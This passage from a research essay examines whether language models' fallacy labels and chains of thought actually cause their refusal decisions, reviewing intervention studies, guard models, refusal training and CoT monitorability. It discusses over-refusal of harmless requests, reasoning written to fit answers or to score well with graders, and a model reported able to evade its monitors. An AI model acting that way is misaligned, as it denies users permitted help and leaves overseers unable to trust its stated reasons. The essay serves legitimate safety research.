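### Interventions that change the mechanism

Probes only observe the model, so a causal claim needs an edit to the text or the activations. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) found in *Schrödinger's CoT* that such an edit can change the process it is meant to measure. They had GPT-OSS-20B add pairs of three-digit numbers in written steps, then changed one digit in a step and checked whether the next output changed to match. It did so 39.3% of the time on average across the steps they tested. Even when the model only had to copy the finished sum into its answer, it gave the original sum about half the time.

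Taken alone, these results suggest that the model often ignores its own working. Kang and colleagues suspected instead that it detected the error and began to rely on other text. To test this, they controlled the model's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one. For one of the addition steps, they compared three conditions:

| Attention pattern | Output matched the edited digit |
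|---|---|
| Free to adjust to the edit | 21.1% |
| Taken from other runs with an edit | 14.7% |
| Taken from runs without an edit | 73.3% |

With the attention pattern from normal runs, the model relied heavily on the step it had seemed to ignore. Patterns from other edited runs had no such effect, so fixing the pattern didn't by itself make the model follow the edit. The 73.3% may not be the natural rate either, because forcing an attention pattern on the model is also an intervention.

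When Kang and colleagues let the model continue writing after an edit, it openly corrected the error in 44 of 60 replies. In another 14, it reached the right sum by inserting an unnecessary step or ignoring its own working. The same chain of thought can therefore contain both steps the model uses and text that justifies an answer it reached another way.

A model that still refuses after the tester inserts "none" as the label may have ignored that label because it was false. The model's own label could still affect the decision in normal use, even if an early probe had already predicted the refusal and seemed to confirm that the label never mattered. The tester may be unable to rule this out on a request that always gets the same label.

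## Making the decision depend on the label

If a model's fallacy labels have no effect on its decisions, a developer can try to make the decisions depend on them. The simplest way is to tell the model more firmly to follow its label. A developer can also have ordinary software turn each label into a decision, or train the model on replies that contain edited labels. Somov and colleagues tried the equivalent of all three on their grading, fact-checking, table and program tasks, none of which involved refusing.

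### Telling the model to follow what it wrote

The standard prompt in these tests didn't mention that anyone might edit the checklist. A model that found a conflict between the checklist and the student's answer could reasonably have assumed the checklist was wrong. Somov and colleagues therefore wrote two stronger prompts. One warned that the checklist might have been altered and gave it priority over the original material. The other called the checklist "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH" and told the model to follow it even against common sense.

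The results were inconsistent. Strong faithfulness, which requires the decision to match the checklist both before and after the edit, rose under the strongest prompt in nine of 12 models on chemistry grading and eight of 12 on fact-checking, but the average gains were only about 3 and 6 points. On fact-checking, Qwen3-32B improved from 50% to 76%, but Qwen3-8B fell from 31% to 21%, and its accuracy dropped from 63% to 39%. On the other two tasks, most models changed by only a few points.

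The equivalent instruction for fallacy labels would be "If you have named a fallacy, refuse." A developer would need to test it on each model separately. A rise in refusals wouldn't show that the decision depends on the label, because the instruction might make the model refuse more often whatever label it writes. The developer would also have to repeat the label edits with the instruction in place.

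### Passing the label to a fixed rule

In the second remedy, the model fills in the checklist and passes it to a program, which computes the decision. Somov and colleagues tested this on eight models, and in most cases the gap between self-consistency and strong faithfulness fell below 3 percentage points. The main exceptions were two small models on chemistry grading, Gemma-2 2B (26 points) and Falcon-3 3B (18 points), which probably had trouble writing a correct call to the program.

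This doesn't show that the models had begun to rely on their checklists. The program computes the grade, so the grade changes as long as the model copies the edited checklist into the call. VERDICT's decisions followed its logical formulas for the same reason.

A fixed rule *C* computes the decision *D* = *C*(*L*) from the label *L*. If the rule converts every fallacy label into "Reject" and "none" into "Proceed", the effect of the label on the system's decision is 1 by construction. The model might still have helped with the dinner claim if it had made the decision itself. The model could also refuse in its own words after the rule returns "Proceed", so the developer has to check that the response matches the rule's output.

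A system that reliably follows its labels may be enough for an operator, but anything that used to influence the decision directly can now influence it through the label. Suppose the words "private dinner" make the model more likely to report a fallacy, even when the user's argument is sound. The system would then refuse because of those words, even though its stated reason would be a flaw in the argument.

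The tool results also show what happens when the model's intermediate text is wrong. Average accuracy across 12 models changed as follows:

| Task | Model decides | Program decides |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry grading | 28% | 29% |
| Fact-checking | 59% | 50% |
| Statements about tables | 49% | 28% |
| Program output | 40% | 30% |

When the models made the decision themselves, they could sometimes reach the right answer despite an error in the checklist, query or trace, which they could not do when the program decided. Badly formed calls probably also caused some of the loss, since Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on fact-checking fell from 52% to 9%.

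Making the decision depend more on a written checklist lowered the models' accuracy on fact-checking. Among the 11 models with results for all three versions, average accuracy was 82% with no checklist, 61% when the model wrote one and then decided itself, and 52% when the program decided.

### The cost of refusing whenever the model names a fallacy

The invented model from the agreement table refused 100 of 200 improper requests and 8 of 100 proper ones. It named a fallacy in 120 of the improper requests and 30 of the proper ones. A rule of refusing exactly when the label is a fallacy would therefore refuse 120 improper requests and 30 proper ones.

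The rule adds 30 refusals of improper requests where the model had named a fallacy but helped anyway, and removes ten where the model had written "none" but refused, for a net gain of 20. It also adds 22 mistaken refusals of proper requests, so the number of correct decisions falls from 192 to 190 out of 300.

Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on the cost of each error and how common improper requests are. Let *w* be the cost of helping with an improper request, relative to the cost of refusing a proper one, and let *π* be the share of requests that are improper. The rule is worthwhile if

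0.10 × *π* × *w* > 0.22 × (1 − *π*)

In the test set, two thirds of the requests are improper, so *w* only has to exceed 1.1. It would have to exceed about 20 if one request in ten were improper, and about 218 if one in a hundred were. A rule that looks harmless on the test set could therefore be a bad choice for an office assistant whose users mostly ask for help with legitimate claims. These figures assume that every request comes with an argument, as in the test set. The model would presumably report fewer fallacies in requests without one.

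More accurate labels would prevent some wrong refusals, but not all. All 100 proper requests in this example have sound arguments, so a perfect labeller would cause no wrong refusals here. But the rule would still refuse the train-ticket claim if the user defended it with a bad argument, because the correct label would name a fallacy.

A developer could make the rule one-sided, so that a fallacy label forces a refusal but "none" leaves the decision to the model. This rule keeps the ten refusals that the first rule loses, so it refuses 130 improper requests in total. It also refuses between 30 and 38 proper requests, depending on how many of the model's original eight wrong refusals followed "none".

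### Asking whether the act is improper

A rule can also use a second answer from the model, about whether the act would be improper regardless of the user's argument. Suppose the model answers "improper" for 180 of the 200 improper requests and 20 of the 100 proper ones. These rates are close to those Meguimtsop and Acuna found when they asked models only for a judgement. Suppose also that, within each group, this answer is unrelated to the fallacy label.

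| The system refuses if | Improper requests refused | Proper requests refused | Correct decisions out of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model decides to (no rule) | 100 | 8 | 192 |
| The label names a fallacy | 120 | 30 | 190 |
| The act is improper | 180 | 20 | 260 |
| Both | 108 | 6 | 202 |
| Either | 192 | 44 | 248 |

The rule with the most correct decisions doesn't use the fallacy label, as we should expect if the dinner claim is improper whatever the user says in its favour. If a rule refuses only when both conditions hold, a user who asks for the same improper help without offering any argument would get it. In practice, the two answers would probably agree more often than we assumed in this table, since a blatant request makes both questions easier to answer correctly.

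If the user's argument might sway the model's judgement of the act, the system can still use the label to decide whether to include the argument. When the model names a fallacy, the system removes the argument and makes a second call asking for a decision on the rest of the request. When the model writes "none", the system keeps the argument, because it may contain a good reason to help. The model then approves the train ticket because of the travel policy and refuses the private dinner.

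This can raise or lower refusals, depending on how the argument was affecting the decision. In the two scenarios from the deletion test, total refusals would rise from 100 to 107 if the argument only persuades, and fall to 88 if a recognised fallacy counts against the user. A developer should therefore run the deletion test before building such a system. As in that test, the edit has to leave the facts in place.

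### Training on edited checklists

Somov and colleagues' third remedy is to train the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of replies to make one reply more likely relative to the other. Each pair followed an edited checklist, query or trace. The preferred reply gave the decision that the edit implied, and the other kept the original answer. The table shows Qwen3-8B before and after training.

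| Task | Strong faithfulness | Self-consistency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry grading | 52% → 73% | 63% → 86% | 30% → 30% |
| Fact-checking | 31% → 29% | 72% → 93% | 63% → 92% |
| Statements about tables | 19% → 26% | 28% → 33% | 46% → 79% |
| Program output | 30% → 37% | 55% → 60% | 46% → 59% |

Most of the improvement on chemistry grading comes from better self-consistency, meaning that the model more often gave the grade its own checklist implied. The share of self-consistent replies that also followed the edit rose only from 83% before training (52 divided by 63) to 85% afterwards. This comparison is rough because the self-consistent replies cover different items before and after training, but it suggests that the model's response to edits changed much less than the jump from 52% to 73% implies.

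On fact-checking, the same share fell from 43% to 31%. The model became far more accurate and almost always agreed with its checklist, but it followed edits no more often than before. A developer who measured only accuracy and agreement would have concluded that the training had worked.

Llama-3.1-8B gained at most 3 points of strong faithfulness on three of the tasks, but it gained 12 points on program output. The program output results varied widely across three training runs (a standard deviation of 14 points), partly because the model sometimes failed to follow the output format.

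Such pairs are harder to build for fallacy labels. When a tester edits a checklist, there is a correct grade to prefer. But if a tester changes the label on the dinner request to "none", following the label would mean helping with an improper claim. Training on that pair would teach the model that a false statement in its reply is enough reason to help, and anyone able to insert text into the reply could exploit this.

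A safer training set would use requests where the quality of the argument should affect the decision. For example, a user might argue that a borderline dinner qualifies as client entertainment because finance approved a similar claim last month. The preferred reply could be to help when the label is "none" and to ask for the written rule when the label is "false analogy". For the private dinner and the train ticket, the preferred decision would stay the same whatever the label. This would train the model to use labels selectively, although no study here has tested whether it works.

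### Guard models whose verdicts contradict their reasons

Some systems use a guard model, a separate model that checks requests or replies for harmful content. Many recent guard models write a rationale before giving a verdict of "harmful" or "unharmful". *ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways the verdict can contradict the rationale. In under-enforcement, the rationale identifies a danger but the verdict is "unharmful". In over-enforcement, the rationale supports a benign reading but the verdict is "harmful".

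Their training method has two stages. In the first, DeepSeek-R1 receives a written safety policy, a text and the correct verdict, and writes a rationale that connects them. A judge model scores each rationale on whether it applies the policy correctly and whether the verdict follows from it, and the researchers train the guard model on the high-scoring examples. In the second stage, they trace which attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) matter most for writing the rationale and which matter most for giving the verdict. They then train the guard model to keep the activations of these two sets of heads, and the difference between those activations, close to their values in the high-scoring examples.

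The table compares how well versions of a 7-billion-parameter guard model detect harmful requests. F1 combines the share of harmful requests that the model catches with the share of its "harmful" verdicts that are correct. The last column is the judge's average consistency score out of 10.

| Version | Average F1 | Judged consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 69.9 | 8.02 |
| First stage only | 81.1 | 9.11 |
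| Second stage only | 75.9 | 9.13 |
| Both stages | 81.6 | 9.39 |

The second stage raised F1 by half a point over the first. Results on harmful replies were similar. The finished model scored slightly higher than GuardReasoner-8B, an earlier guard model that also writes rationales, with 81.6 versus 80.8 on requests and 81.7 versus 81.2 on replies.

This is useful evidence that training can reduce contradictions between reasons and verdicts, but weaker evidence that it gives the reasons more effect on the verdicts. The judge reads the rationale and the verdict and checks whether they fit together, which is a more careful version of the agreement table. Wang and colleagues did not edit a rationale and check whether the verdict changed. Their teacher model also had each verdict before it wrote the rationale, so the training examples were explanations written to fit an answer. A guard model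 could learn to produce both the rationale and the verdict from the same features of the text.

Judged consistency is a poor target by itself, as a comparison in the same study shows. When DPO replaced the second stage, the model's verdicts were judged to fit its reasons better than under the full method (consistency scores of 9.65 against 9.36 for requests, in a separate set of runs), but they were less accurate (F1 of 80.7 against 81.6).

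### Training on reasons without a refusal

Another approach changes the refusals in the training data. Safety training examples usually begin with a stock phrase such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that", followed by a reason. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, separated the two by training four small base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples. The safety examples contained the stock phrase, the reason, or both.

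The table shows how often two of the models complied after training. The harmless requests contain alarming words, as in a question about how to "blow up" a balloon. Each range covers two test sets.

| Model | Safety examples contained | Complied with harmful requests | Complied with harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Phrase and reason | 2% | 39–41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reason only | 2–6% | 60–71% |
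| Mistral-7B | Phrase and reason | 0–1% | 49–55% |
| Mistral-7B | Reason only | 4–6% | 75–77% |

Removing the phrase greatly reduced over-refusal but slightly increased harmful compliance on most of these tests. When GPT-5.1 judged the replies instead of the original Llama judge, the difference in harmful compliance across all four models was at most 3 points, in no consistent direction.

Llama complied with more harmless requests after training on reasons that named the requested act than after training on general ones. It complied with 72–80% of them after training on "Counterfeiting money is illegal", compared with 60–66% after "Engaging in this kind of behavior is illegal". It also complied with slightly more harmful requests after training on the specific reasons, at 4–5% compared with 2–3%.

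Much of the problem with the stock phrase seems to come from using the same one every time. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every reason, compliance with harmless requests fell to 44–46%, nearly as low as with the apology. Using 15 different refusal phrases raised it to 55%, still lower than after training on reasons alone. They also measured which words in a request most affected the model's certainty about the first word of its response. After training on reasons alone, these words were informative in 78 of 79 harmless requests. With the stock phrase included, they were informative in seven, and in 48 the effect centred on a risky-sounding word.

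Fallacy labels from a fixed list also give responses a predictable opening. If every "appeal to common practice" label in the training data precedes a refusal, the model may learn to refuse in response to those words or the label's format. Including labels before helpful replies too, as Intent-FT did with stated intentions, should weaken this association.

The study doesn't test whether a reason causes a refusal. In the reason-only examples, the explanation that counterfeiting is illegal serves as the refusal, so there is no later decision for it to influence. Better training on reasons may improve both the text and the decisions without making the decisions depend on the text.

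### Labels written for the grader

Rewarding correct labels may not make a model use them when deciding whether to refuse. Suppose reinforcement learning gives a reply one point for a correct label and one for a correct decision. One version of the model bases its decision on the label, while another uses the words of the request to produce the label and the decision separately. On ordinary requests, both versions write the same replies and earn two points each, so the reward doesn't favour the first over the second.

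Rewarding agreement between the label and the decision doesn't make the decision depend on the label. If the user's argument has led the model to help with the dinner claim, the model can earn the reward by writing "none" and helping. If the grader rewards labels that sound critical, the model may learn to write a convincing criticism of the argument while its decision still depends on something else. In both cases, the reward changes the label without making it affect the decision. Only a reward that compares decisions after different labels for the same request can distinguish a model whose decision depends on the label from one whose decision doesn't, which is why Somov and colleagues trained on edits.

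Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter*, report that they tried to penalise unfaithful reasoning and that answers often remained independent of the reasoning. But the methods they describe don't include a training penalty. They told a model that an auditor would read its reasoning and that it should disclose any strategies, then scored the text from 0 to 100 for signs of manipulation. The score rose by an average of 5.1 points, as would be expected because the prompt asked for such disclosures.

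To test whether reasoning mattered, the researchers used a different set-up, with a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and eight scripted problems. They replaced the model's activations on the reasoning text with activations from a version without that text. They then compared the fall in the answer's probability with the effect of the same replacement at other, randomly chosen tokens, which gave an influence score from 0 to 1. Averaged across layers, the score was zero on four of the eight problems and highest, at 0.56, on a logic problem with a wrong answer. On four problems, it reached 1 in some layers.

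This second test didn't use the monitoring prompt, so the study can't show whether monitoring or penalties make a model rely more on its reasoning. It does show that a scoring program can rate text as more revealing even when there is no evidence that the text influences the answer more.

In a May 2026 announcement reproduced in CommunityOne's *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis*, OpenAI said that it avoids penalising misaligned reasoning during reinforcement learning so that monitors can continue to learn from it. It also disclosed that graders had accidentally seen some chains of thought during the training of released models. OpenAI fixed the problem and found no clear evidence that the exposure had harmed monitoring. An outside assessment, Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, mostly agreed with the company's analysis.

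A model's reasoning may become less informative even if graders never see it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict properties of a model's behaviour, such as deception, and reported that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not appear to reduce it by much. In September 2026, however, the model card for GPT-6 Astra reported "a substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

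OpenAI adds that Astra-class models could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, a finding that comes largely from tests in which the model was told to evade them. The company judges Astra less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. Grading may not explain the decrease, since successive models differ in many other ways.

Monitorability also differs from faithfulness, since even a post-hoc fallacy label can help a monitor predict refusals. But if training shapes the label to score well with a grader, the label may no longer be useful even for prediction. This is a particular risk for fallacy labels because they appear in the visible reply, which graders normally read in full. To reduce this risk, a developer can remove the label before grading and reward only the answer. The labels may then become less accurate because nothing rewards accuracy,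 so the developer would have to keep checking them on separate requests whose correct labels are known.
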